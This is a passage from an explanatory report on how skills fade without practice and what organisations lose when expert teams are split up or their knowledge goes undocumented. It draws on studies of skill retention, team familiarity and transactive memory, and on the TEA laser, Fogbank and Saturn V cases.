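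Few of these studies lasted long enough to resemble a real gap in practice. Of the 178 results that Arthur and colleagues analysed, 92 came from tests within a week of training and only three from tests after more than a year. About 88 per cent came from laboratories. The average loss did not rise steadily with time. It was 1.01 standard deviations after gaps of one to seven days and 0.65 after gaps of one to three months, presumably because researchers tested different tasks over different gaps. The figures show that skills fade without practice, but they are not a reliable guide to how quickly.

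Arthur and colleagues also compared types of task and test. The losses below are averages over gaps of every length.

| Comparison | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Speed: 0.32 | Accuracy: 1.00 |
| Type of task | Physical: 0.75 | Cognitive: 1.15 |
| Structure of the task | Fixed sequence of steps: 0.71 | Continuous or open-ended: 1.04 |
| Conditions of the later test | Same as in training: 0.94 | Different: 2.07 |

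Some of these differences are less certain than others. Earlier reviews concluded that fixed sequences, such as a pilot's checks before take-off, fade faster than open-ended tasks. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but they doubted this finding because 85 of the 120 results for open-ended tasks came from cognitive tasks, which fade faster anyway. The figure for changed test conditions comes from only four results.

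The figure for cognitive tasks may also overstate the loss for people at work. Arthur and colleagues counted mental rehearsal as practice, so they excluded studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads during the gap. Other researchers had found that mental rehearsal helps people retain cognitive skills more than it helps them retain physical ones. Someone who keeps thinking about an old problem in a new job may therefore lose less than these studies suggest.

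The finding that accuracy declines faster than speed is better supported. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports, many of them covering longer periods without practice. People lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without practice, and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen. An organisation that monitors only how quickly returning staff finish a task could therefore miss much of the decline.

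*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation that drew on 457 sources, covers only skills with a physical component. It defines a procedural skill as a learned action that involves movement. Preparing a recipe counts, but reciting its steps does not. Inserting a breathing tube would also count, but deciding from test results whether an AI model is dangerous would not.

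Overlearning means continuing to practise after first getting a task right. If a soldier needs ten attempts to assemble a machine gun without a mistake, five more attempts are 50 per cent overlearning. The extra practice makes the task more automatic, gives the learner more feedback and builds confidence, which reduces anxiety in a later test. An earlier meta-analysis found a moderate benefit. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak one, but just 30 of their results included information on overlearning, and the amounts of extra practice were too similar for a good test.

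They also doubted that a skill should count as learned after one flawless attempt. People keep improving after they stop making mistakes, but a test that only counts mistakes cannot measure that improvement. Two trainees with perfect scores may therefore differ considerably in how much they remember a year later, and the same could be true of two members of a working team.

Resuscitation is one of the better-studied skills that people may need urgently after months without using them. *Effectiveness and sustainability of neonatal resuscitation training programs in reducing neonatal mortality* (Rachmawati, Kain and Forster, 2026) reviews 52 studies from low- and middle-income countries. In five studies where health workers received no further support after the course, knowledge scores had fallen by 7 to 28 per cent and skill scores by 4 to 35 per cent at the last test, up to a year later.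 These figures are rough because most of the non-randomised studies in the review had no control group.

Other reviews of resuscitation training differ on how quickly skills decline. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, says that skills such as pressing the chest to the right depth deteriorate rapidly. But *Skill retention after school-based CPR training* (2025), which combined 18 studies of children, found that their skills lasted at least two to four months. The results after six to eight months were less clear, and the declines were not statistically significant. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

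Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers tested. A child tested on whether she remembers to call an ambulance and where to place her hands may keep most of her score for months, while a nurse tested on the depth of each chest compression can lose marks much sooner. So saying that a skill lasts six months means little without saying how well the person must perform it.

### Staff who stay but change jobs

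A reassigned expert fits neither λ nor γ. Former colleagues can still ask her questions, but she adds no new experience, and her old skill may fade faster than that of people who still practise.

The ambulance study also does not show where between the two rates a reassigned paramedic would fall. David and Brachet dated each departure by the paramedic's last ambulance call, so a paramedic who moved to a desk in the same company would count as a leaver. γ may therefore already include some people who still worked for the company. It is reasonable to expect a company to keep more of a paramedic's knowledge after a reassignment than after a resignation, if colleagues know to ask and the new manager gives the paramedic time to answer. But nobody has used these records to measure how much more.

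Moving to similar work may not preserve the old skill either. The Mississippi paramedics also attended medical emergencies such as strokes and cardiac arrests, where they worked under pressure and sometimes used the same techniques as on trauma calls. David and Brachet found little evidence that this experience made the paramedics faster at trauma calls. When David and Brachet added it to their model, the estimated retention of trauma experience fell from 0.71 to 0.64. They suggest that one kind of work may interfere with memory of the other, but the fall is well within the margin of error.

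Tatel describes a closer parallel in trainee surgeons who interrupt their clinical training for a research appointment. Both the trainees and their senior supervising doctors felt that the trainees were less proficient at complex technical tasks when they returned to the operating theatre. These are impressions rather than test scores, but the trainees had stayed in the profession and had good reason to keep up their skills.

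Applying any of these rates directly to a safety evaluator who moves to a product team would be a mistake. A paramedic attends a timed trauma call every few days, whereas an evaluator may only rarely see a really dangerous result and may wait months to find out whether she judged it correctly. Her work is also closer to the cognitive, accuracy-based tasks in which skill faded fastest in the laboratory, although most people in those experiments were beginners who had just learned an unfamiliar task.

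Ambulance dispatchers must also send the nearest crew, so a company cannot save its hardest cases for the paramedic who best remembers how to treat them. A research group can assign problems this way, which may reduce the effect of one person's fading skill while the group stays together. David and Brachet chose ambulances partly because they could attribute the result of each call to one paramedic and one driver, and they warn that their findings may not apply to work that people produce jointly.

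## What is lost when colleagues are separated

When managers split up a team by reassigning its members, the team loses the fit between them even if nobody forgets anything. Psychologists have produced this loss in the laboratory by training people together and then giving them new partners. Management researchers and economists have looked for it among surgeons, programmers and inventors. However, some research teams did worse when their members had been together for many years.

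### How transactive memory works

The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea of transactive memory in the 1980s, at first to describe how couples divide up what they have to remember. One partner knows when the car needs servicing, the other knows the names of the children's teachers, and each can ask for what the other knows. Work groups do much the same. Kush (2016), in *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems*, gives the example of a hardware specialist and a software specialist at a printer repair firm. Neither needs to remember the details of the other's subject while they can ask each other.

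Such a system builds up in steps. People see or hear who does what well, and remember it. They then pass new information on a subject to the colleague who handles that subject and stop trying to retain it themselves. When a question comes up, they know whom to ask, and they become more or less confident in that colleague's expertise depending on how good the answer is.

Researchers usually judge how developed a group's transactive memory is by looking for specialisation, trust in each other's expertise and smooth coordination. All three help a group while it stays together and can suffer when it breaks up.

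Specialisation lets a group know more than any one member could learn, but it leaves each member with gaps. An engineer who has always left the statistics to a colleague may be excellent at her half of the job but unable to do the other half. If she moves to a team with two engineers like her and no statistician, she will be less useful even though her skills haven't changed.

Trust matters most where expertise is tacit. If an experienced tester says that a result looks wrong but cannot explain why, colleagues who have seen her be right before will probably stop and check. New colleagues, who have no such record to go on, may reasonably ask for an explanation first.

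Coordination depends on people predicting what the others will do. The Steinway workers brought glue and clamps before anyone called for them because they knew how Valentine Toussaint worked. With a stranger in charge of the soundboard, they would have had to wait for instructions while the glue cooled.

### The radio experiments

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, tested whether groups gain from this kind of shared knowledge. They taught 90 business students to assemble the AM half of a radio from a kit with a circuit board and dozens of components. The students worked in groups of three. In half the groups, members trained together and practised on one radio. In the other half, each member trained alone. Everyone saw the same 15-minute demonstration and had up to 30 minutes to practise.

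A week later, each group spent seven minutes writing down how to build the radio, then had up to 30 minutes to build one without looking at these notes. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made about 60 per cent fewer errors, but they were no faster.

The researchers also filmed the groups, and two judges rated them for specialisation, trust and coordination. Groups that had trained together scored higher on all three. Once the analysis took these scores into account, the type of training no longer predicted the number of errors. The two types of group did not differ in motivation or in how much their members liked one another. Members who had trained together said "we" more often, but this did not explain their lower error rate.

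The ratings are the weakest part of the evidence. One of the two judges knew the hypotheses and how each group had trained. A group may also look well coordinated only because it makes few mistakes, which would make coordination appear to cause the good result.

Moreland, Argote and Ranjani Krishnan repeated the experiment with 186 students and added two conditions. In the first, students trained alone and then did a short team-building exercise with their future partners. In the second, students trained in a group, learned at the end of the session that they would be changing groups, and built the radio a week later with people who had trained in other groups. This second condition is the closest laboratory parallel to reassignment, since everybody had practised the task in a group and nobody had left the experiment.

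| How members trained | What they knew a week later | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Together, and stayed together | The task and one another's skills | About half as many as those who trained alone |
| Together, then changed groups | The task and their former partners' skills | No better than those who trained alone |
| Alone | The task | The standard of comparison |
| Alone, then did team-building | The task and their partners, but not their partners' skills | No better than those who trained alone |

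The reshuffled groups lost the whole benefit of training together, but they did no worse than groups whose members had trained alone. General experience of working in a group did not help them, and getting acquainted did not help the groups that did the team-building exercise.

People who practise on a shared radio might learn less individually, and the reshuffling might have exposed this. A third experiment, with 78 students, tested that possibility. The students expected to build the radio as a group, but the experimenters had each of them build one alone. Those who had trained together did slightly worse than those who had trained alone, but the difference was not significant. The two types of training had therefore produced individuals of about equal skill, and the extra ability of the jointly trained groups appeared only when the members worked together.

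Before building their radios, the students in this third experiment also answered questions about one another. Those who had trained together described their partners' strengths and weaknesses in more detail, judged them more accurately and agreed with one another more. They were more likely to think that each person knew things the others did not.

In a later experiment by Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky, people received information about their partners' skills instead of training with them. Kush reports that these groups did as well as groups that had trained together. This suggests that an organisation can restore part of what it loses in a reorganisation by telling people what their new colleagues are good at. But the experimenters had measured everyone's skill at a short task with a known right answer. An organisation seldom has such accurate information about its experts, and people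 may not trust a stranger's judgement because of a written description.

The students in these groups had also known each other for less than an hour. A team that has worked together for three years will have divided its knowledge much further than three students working on one radio, so it may have more to lose. However, its members can still telephone one another after they separate, and the students could not.

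### When only part of a team changes

Reorganisations often leave part of a team in place, and such a team can perform worse than a completely new one. *Group Cognition, Membership Change, and Performance* (Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues, 2007) compared groups that kept all their members, groups in which some members changed and groups whose members were all new to one another. According to a summary in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018), groups in which one person had been replaced did worse than both the intact groups and the completely new ones.

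The remaining members had kept the division of labour from their original group. Suppose Ann wires the radio, Ben places the components and Cara identifies the resistors. Cara leaves and is replaced by Dev, who is the best at wiring. Ann and Ben keep doing their own jobs and expect Dev to take over Cara's, so the group's best wirer ends up doing a job he does not know. Three strangers would have had no existing division of labour, so they would have had to find out what each of them could do.

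In a supplementary study, Lewis and colleagues told the long-standing members, before they began, to think about what the group knew, and this was enough to avoid the inefficiency. The old division of labour does harm mainly because people carry on with it without thinking. A group that checks whether its roles still suit its members can keep what its long-standing members know about each other and also use what the newcomer brings.

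Kush's own experiment, in which 68 groups of three built an electrical circuit, did not reproduce the harm. Kush varied how the members trained and whether one of them was replaced, and expected replacement to do the most damage to the groups with the strongest transactive memory, because their members depended most on each other. Replacement had no direct effect on transactive memory or on errors, and the groups with a strong transactive memory were less affected. Groups with a weak one suffered when a member was replaced, unless they also changed who did what.

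The results may differ because knowing who knows what has two effects after someone leaves. It encourages the remaining members to keep their old roles, but it also lets them identify exactly what knowledge they have lost. Which effect is larger may depend on the task and on whether anything prompts the group to reconsider its roles. Both studies suggest that keeping the same roles can be harmful, though Kush found that changing them helped only groups with a weak transactive memory.

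How members communicate also matters. Argote and colleagues gave 109 groups of four a problem-solving task and a creative task, and had them communicate by text message. In some groups everyone could write to everyone else, while in others all messages had to go through one central member. Halfway through, the experimenters replaced a member in half of the groups.

Fully connected groups did better than groups with a central member when membership was stable, because their members learned more about each other's strengths and adapted their way of working to suit them. But groups with a central member did better when someone was replaced, because the newcomer could see at once how the group worked. These groups also had fewer channels and wrote more often along each one, so members soon found out what the newcomer could do.

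A close-knit team of experts is more like a fully connected group than a wheel-shaped one. It gets good results by fitting the work to particular people, which makes it harder for anyone else to join. The wheel-shaped groups lost less, but they had also gained less from staying together. The experiment was short and used small groups of students, so it provides little evidence about what happens once a newcomer has had several months to learn how the others work.

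### Surgeons, programmers and inventors

In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons who operate at more than one hospital. A surgeon brings the same skill and training to each hospital, so any difference in results has to come from something else. They used Pennsylvania records of 38,577 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. Patients were less likely to die when their surgeon had recently operated more often at the same hospital, but the surgeon's recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

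This is surprising because surgery looks like an individual skill. A surgeon's familiarity with a hospital includes its equipment, layout and procedures as well as its nurses and anaesthetists, and the study could not separate their effects. Good results at a hospital may also attract more patients to the surgeon there, which would explain some of the link. The finding is therefore good evidence that part of a surgeon's performance depends on the hospital, but weaker evidence that it depends on the colleagues.

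Software projects allow a more direct measure of how well people know each other's work. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, used the records of an Indian software services firm, where programmers move from project to project and rarely work with exactly the same people twice. They defined team familiarity as the average number of times that each member had worked with each of the others:

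F = (total of past joint projects, counted over every pair) / (n(n−1)/2)

Here n is the number of members, and the denominator is the number of pairs in the team. Teams with greater familiarity performed better, as did teams whose members had more experience in their current roles. Years of service at the firm, which managers often use as a measure of experience, had no consistent relationship with performance.

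In a 2013 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Huckman and Staats reported that when team members' familiarity with one another was 50 per cent higher at the firm Wipro, projects had 19 per cent fewer defects and strayed 30 per cent less from their budgets. These figures are associations. Managers may keep successful teams together and break up failing ones, which would make familiarity look more useful than it is.

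The formula also shows why a headcount understates what a reorganisation disrupts. A team of eight has 28 pairs. If a manager splits it into two teams of four, each new team has six pairs, so 12 of the original 28 remain. The organisation has kept all eight people but broken 57 per cent of their working relationships. If the eight go to eight different teams, it has broken all of them. Replacing one member of the original team would break seven pairs, or a quarter, although only an eighth of the staff has changed.

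Some pairs of colleagues are more valuable than others. In *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, Staats (2012) analysed all the software projects that a large Indian firm completed over three years. People gained significantly more from having worked together in the same place than from having worked together at a distance. Familiarity may also matter more when members have less in common. In another study of software teams, Huckman and Staats (2009) found that teams whose members differed widely in experience did worse, but that in some cases familiarity was linked to better performance among these teams.

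It is hard to show that separating colleagues causes a loss, because people usually choose their collaborators or have managers who choose for them. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell avoided this problem in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018) by studying inventors whose collaborator had died young. They linked the patents of US inventors from 1996 to 2012 to tax records, and compared the surviving collaborators with similar inventors who had not lost a collaborator this way. An early death has little to do with how well a collaboration is going, so the difference between the two groups is a fairly good measure of the partnership's value.

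Eight years after a collaborator's death, surviving inventors earned about 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have and had about 15 per cent fewer patents, weighted by later citations. The losses were greatest where the two had worked together closely. Jaravel and colleagues concluded that collaborators build up something of value together over time, which neither can take to a new partner. They also examined whether the death had disrupted the firm, cut the survivor off from a wider network or removed a more senior partner from whom the survivor was learning, but none of these was the main explanation.

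The surviving inventors kept their own skills, as reassigned staff do, but they lost access to everything their partner knew. A partner who had only moved to another department could still give advice, so the loss would probably be smaller than 15 per cent. The persistence of the loss is perhaps the more useful finding, because the gap should have closed well before the eighth year if finding a new partner were enough to make up for losing the old one.

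### Airline crews on their first day

Advocates of stable teams often cite a 1994 study by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which reviewed 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. The study found that 73 per cent happened on the crew's first day together and 44 per cent on its first flight together.

The percentages rest on few cases. The Board knew whether the crew were on their first day together in only 15 of the accidents, and in 11 of those (73 per cent) they were. It knew whether they were on their first flight together in 16, and in 7 of those they were. Neither figure means much unless we know how often crews are new to each other on days without an accident. Airlines change their crews constantly, so first days are common.

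The strength of this evidence depends on how long crews usually stayed together. If they stayed together for four days at a time, a quarter of all crew days would be first days. Chance would then put 11 or more of 15 accidents on a first day only about once in 9,000 times, and the finding would be strong evidence of danger. If they stayed together for two days, half of all crew days would be first days, and chance would put that many accidents on a first day about 6 per cent of the time. If many crews flew together for only a day, 73 per cent might be no more than one would expect. The figure of 73 per cent does not account for these differences, so it does not measure the extra risk of an unfamiliar crew.

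A NASA experiment is better evidence, because it compared crews on the same task. Clayton Foushee, John Lauber and colleagues (1986) put airline crews through a realistic flight in a simulator. Some had just finished a multi-day trip and others were returning from time off. The crews coming off a trip were more tired but made fewer serious errors. Many of them had just been flying together, and when the researchers regrouped all the crews by whether the pilots had recently flown with each other, that shared experience accounted for the difference. The sample was small, but the result is notable because fatigue should have led to more errors.

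Pilots are also a hard test of the idea, because they follow standard procedures and checklists so that any captain can fly with any first officer. If a few days together still improve their performance, those procedures have not made colleagues fully interchangeable.

### When familiarity stops helping

The best-known evidence against keeping teams together comes from Katz (1980), *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1982. Katz studied 50 project teams in the research and development laboratory of a large American corporation. The teams had between 3 and 15 members, and the members' average time on their project ranged from a few months in some teams to almost 13 years in others.

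On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the engineers and scientists listed everyone with whom they had talked about work. Department managers and laboratory directors separately rated the projects they knew well from one to seven. Ratings were highest for teams whose members had spent an average of two to four years on the project, and significantly lower where the average was under a year and a half or at least five years. None of the ten longest-serving teams was among the laboratory's better performers.

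Members of long-serving teams also had fewer conversations with one another, with other divisions such as marketing and manufacturing, and with professionals outside the company. When Katz allowed for these differences in communication, time on the project no longer predicted performance. Katz suggested that such teams had come to believe that outsiders had little to teach them, an attitude that engineers call "not invented here".

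Katz's tests suggest that the pattern did not arise because the long-serving teams had older or weaker engineers. Neither the members' age nor their years at the laboratory explained it once Katz accounted for time on the project. When the company later introduced senior technical posts, it promoted 19 per cent of the engineers from long-serving teams to them, against 12 per cent of those from mid-length teams. People who had recently joined a long-serving team talked about as little as its veterans did, so the habit seems to have belonged to the group more than to individuals.

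The study has other weaknesses. It compared different teams at one time and did not follow any team as it aged, so Katz warned that it could not establish that performance declines with the years. The laboratory may have broken up some good teams by promoting their members and left the mediocre ones in place. When managers rated a team, they could also take into account how well it cooperated with other parts of the company, so a team that talked less to marketing might have got a lower rating regardless of the quality of its technical work.

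Three earlier studies had found a similar rise and fall, which makes it less likely that this laboratory was a special case. But the peak came at 16 months in one study, just under four years in another, and between three and four years in the third, so there is no good basis for a rule that a team should break up after a certain number of years.

Katz's explanation fits well with the radio experiments. Members of a long-serving team know what to expect of each other and have settled who does what, so they need to talk less. The same knowledge let the students build a radio with fewer errors, and it saves effort when the problem is familiar. If the problem changes, the members may go on relying on an outdated view of what they collectively know, much as the remaining members did in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues.

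Newcomers can disturb such habits. Argote and colleagues cite a 1960s study in which changing the membership of groups of scientists improved their performance, and a later one in which newcomers made existing members more creative. They add that a group benefits from a newcomer's ideas only if it accepts the newcomer, which a close-knit group may fail to do.

Teams facing new problems may still benefit from having worked together. Argote and Ren (2012) describe a computer simulation in which transactive memory was worth more when problems changed and knowledge went out of date than when problems stayed the same. *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer* (Lewis, Lange and Gillis, 2005) reports an experiment in which groups with an established transactive memory that had done two related tasks were more likely to grasp the principles behind them. Knowing whom to ask is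 useful even when nobody has seen the problem before, but there is a danger that team members will stop asking or will ask only each other.

The loss also depends on the kind of work. According to Lewis and Herndon (2011), transactive memory helps most with tasks that need several kinds of deep expertise and close coordination, and in which people can find out who is competent. It adds little where everyone does the same job side by side. A team of eight call handlers would lose much less from a reshuffle than eight people who jointly decide whether a new AI model is safe to release.

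Katz's results support adding new members to established teams from time to time, as Katz recommended, which keeps most of the working relationships in place. The results are sometimes taken as an argument for breaking up such teams, but disbanding a team that has been together for six years sends its members into groups where they have no shared history. Groups with a short history also performed poorly in Katz's laboratory.

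## Why written records do not fully preserve a skill

When managers disband a team, they can keep its documents and equipment in the hope that a later team will work from them. Scientists and engineers have often tried to reproduce other people's successful work from written accounts, and they usually found that the accounts left out something they needed. In some cases, the writers had not known about it themselves.

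### Building a laser from published papers

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. These lasers need an even electrical discharge, but at higher pressures the current tends to jump through the gas in an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser rather than along it. In 1970 it announced the Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser.

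The device was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the skill of building a TEA laser spread. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed their members in depth and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had one working, through visits, telephone calls or a period of work there. Advice from people who had not built one was not enough. In two cases, scientists tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but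 no practical experience, and failed.

In a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what a visit could supply. The circuit diagram shows a wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Someone who has seen a working laser will build a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode, while someone with only the diagram will naturally put it on the bench. The laser then does not work, because the longer wire has too much inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current).

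Contact could also have shown builders which instructions they did not need to follow closely. For one version of the laser, the original developers supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and implied that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory could not manage the machining. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

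The laser's developers could not have written complete instructions, because they did not fully understand it themselves. One of them had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory learned only from experience that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought unimportant. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

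Secrecy explains some of these failures. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. The early articles served mainly to establish who had been first. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article contained "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. The failures therefore do not prove that better instructions were impossible. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that planned to build from it still telephoned the authors first to check the tolerances, and changed its electrode material as a result. Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory would succeed.

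Collins also warned that the case was untypical because the field was new and experimental, so the scientists had learned little of the necessary tacit knowledge during their training. But the argument extends to established and theoretical subjects. A teacher can explain in a week how to solve an equation by moving terms from one side to the other, but only to a pupil who already knows how to use symbols. No textbook lists all the rules for using them. For instance, *x* means the same in chalk as in ink but may stand for a different number in the next problem.

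Anyone who writes a manual likewise has to guess what its readers already know. The guess is most likely to be right when the readers are colleagues who trained in the same way, but after a team has broken up, the readers are more likely to be strangers. In the laser study, the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much relevant expertise it already had.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. It needed new Fogbank, which it had last made in quantity in the 1980s. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material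 had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, leaving only a small pilot plant.

The NNSA recognised the danger from the start and planned three safeguards:

- **A new plant.** The NNSA meant to open it in March 2005, which would have left two years to relearn the process. It opened about a year late.
- **The pilot plant.** Staff were to practise there while builders worked on the new plant. The NNSA moved the money to other programmes in 2003 and resumed the work only in 2004. Staff then found that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but they did less of this work than planned.
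- **A substitute material.** The NNSA dropped this idea in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme described that kind of assumption as often wrong.

In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million was spent on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

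Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the nuclear components of the W76, explained the technical failure in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", which TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes and summarises. Most of the original staff were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. The new Fogbank was too pure to work as intended, because it lacked an impurity that the old process had left in the material. The original makers had never documented the impurity's role or deliberately controlled how much of it remained. Once the new team understood this, it changed the process to put the impurity back.

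The retired staff could not have warned their successors about something they did not know, so better records or exit interviews would probably have missed it too. The old plant had kept the right conditions by continuing to run in the same way. Experienced staff might still have recognised sooner that something was wrong with the new batches, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether they would have.

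The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the NNSA's statement that it "did not lose the recipe". The agency attributed the trouble to the normal difficulties of starting to produce a complex material, though it accepted that the retirement of experienced staff had made the task harder. It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. The agency had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but part of the disagreement is about what counts as losing the recipe. The NNSA had enough information to reconstruct the process, but the reconstructed process did not at first produce usable material.

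Forgetting caused only part of the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and management contributed at least as much as the lack of trained staff. GAO's findings largely support this view: the new plant was late because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and because the manager of the warhead programme had no authority over construction. The plant's delay matched the programme's almost exactly. Still, the NNSA had wanted two years of trial production because it had lost the skill, and the late opening halved the time it had to relearn.

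### Can a technology be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections to argue that designing these weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which designers pass on to the next generation in person. If design stopped and the last designers had no successors, the skill would be lost even though the documents survived. Nuclear weapons would then be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense, because anyone who wanted to build them again would have to reinvent some of the technology rather than copy it.

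The two sociologists illustrated the point in The Independent with the wartime Manhattan Project. Its physicists at first expected that producing the plutonium or enriched uranium would be hard, but that turning it into a bomb would not be. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

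This is good evidence that knowing the physics was not enough. It is weaker evidence of how long a second attempt would take, because later builders would have two advantages over the first builders.

A team trying to recover a lost skill would know that the task can be done. The inventors of the TEA laser had persisted despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not possibly work. Nobody who started after the announcement had to overcome that doubt, and within eighteen months seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. They learned from the announcement that the effort was worth making and roughly what to attempt, but they had to learn the rest from people who had done it.

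Later builders would also have better tools. In 2000, computer simulations at Los Alamos could not show conclusively that a substitute would work exactly as Fogbank did. By 2007, the simulations had improved enough for the NNSA to start developing a substitute. Engineers can sometimes use new technology to work around a lost skill instead of recovering it. But simulations can make people overconfident. GAO describes how the NNSA, when it refurbished the B61 bomb, assumed that computer analysis would be enough to design a component that would pass its physical test. It left no time in the schedule for failures, and some of the tests failed.

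These advantages weaken the claim but do not refute it. Rebuilding would probably be faster than inventing, but not necessarily as easy as following instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed only that rebuilding would have some of the characteristics of reinvention.

No country has yet fully tested the argument. The United States ended underground nuclear tests in 1992 and stopped developing weapons with new, untested designs, but its laboratories still refurbish old warheads and simulate how they work. Researchers still disagree about what would make disarmament hard to reverse. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) approaches the question through the sociology of science and technology, because most earlier work focused on arms control, law and verification.

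### The Saturn V plans

NASA kept the blueprints of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, although a well-known story says it lost them. The Los Angeles Times' *Saturn V Blueprints* (1994), a reader's letter correcting the story, pointed out that the blueprints were on microfilm at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. A federal archive in Georgia held another 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents. John Lewis, who had looked for the plans without success, told a version of the story in a 1996 book, which Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* (2017) quotes.

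The surviving records of the Saturn V rocket are incomplete. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, whose author had visited several of the archives, reports that hundreds of thousands of pages survive, but with considerable gaps. NASA never had a complete set. Different contractors built the first and second stages, did not share their documentation with each other, and did not have to keep it after their contracts ended unless the contract required it. The specialised tools used to build the rocket are also gone. Ask MetaFilter's *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans?* (2008) quotes Paul Shawcross of NASA's Office of Inspector General, who considered the main obstacle to rebuilding the rocket to be the hundreds of thousands of parts that nobody makes any more.

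NASA made a serious effort to preserve the most important part of the Saturn V, the F-1 engine, five of which powered the rocket's first stage. Rocketdyne, which built the engines, compiled twenty volumes of technical material. It also recorded interviews with the people who had designed and made them, asking which parts had been difficult and what tricks they had learned. The interviews captured things that experienced workers knew but had never needed to write down. NASA also kept several engines for engineers to take apart and examine.

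In 1992 Rocketdyne estimated that it could put the F-1A, an improved version of the F-1 engine, into production for $315 million, against $1.77 billion for the original development programme (both in 1991 dollars). The difference does not show how much the documents alone were worth, because the company was also counting on people with F-1 experience. It had identified 248 who still worked there and 76 retired staff who were available. The estimate apparently left out the cost of reactivating the engine's special test stands. NASA did not order the engine, so nobody found out whether the estimate was right.

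Two decades later, NASA engineers reverse-engineered the F-1. According to an article quoted in Slashdot's *How NASA Brought the F-1 Rocket Engine Back To Life*, the design documents were still on file but did not fully describe the hardware. Workers had built each engine by hand, and each had undocumented quirks, so the original drawings were an incomplete guide even to the engines NASA had in storage.

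NASA also test-fired an F-1 gas generator, the part that drives the engine's pumps, with new components made by 3-D printing. The test was meant to show whether the printing method was suitable for building new engine designs, according to the caption of NASA's *F-1 Gas Generator test*. It shows that engineers could make one part of the old engine work with modern methods, but not that they could have resumed production of the whole engine.

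An organisation may never need to recover a lost skill. The Space Review argues that a modern rocket manufacturer would not want the original plans, because welding methods, materials and machine tools have changed so much. A new engine design will do if it produces enough thrust. But the Navy strongly preferred real Fogbank, because warheads containing it had passed nuclear tests. A lost skill therefore matters most when someone needs the same product again and cannot easily confirm that a different one works as well.

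### Knowledge in machines, routines and people

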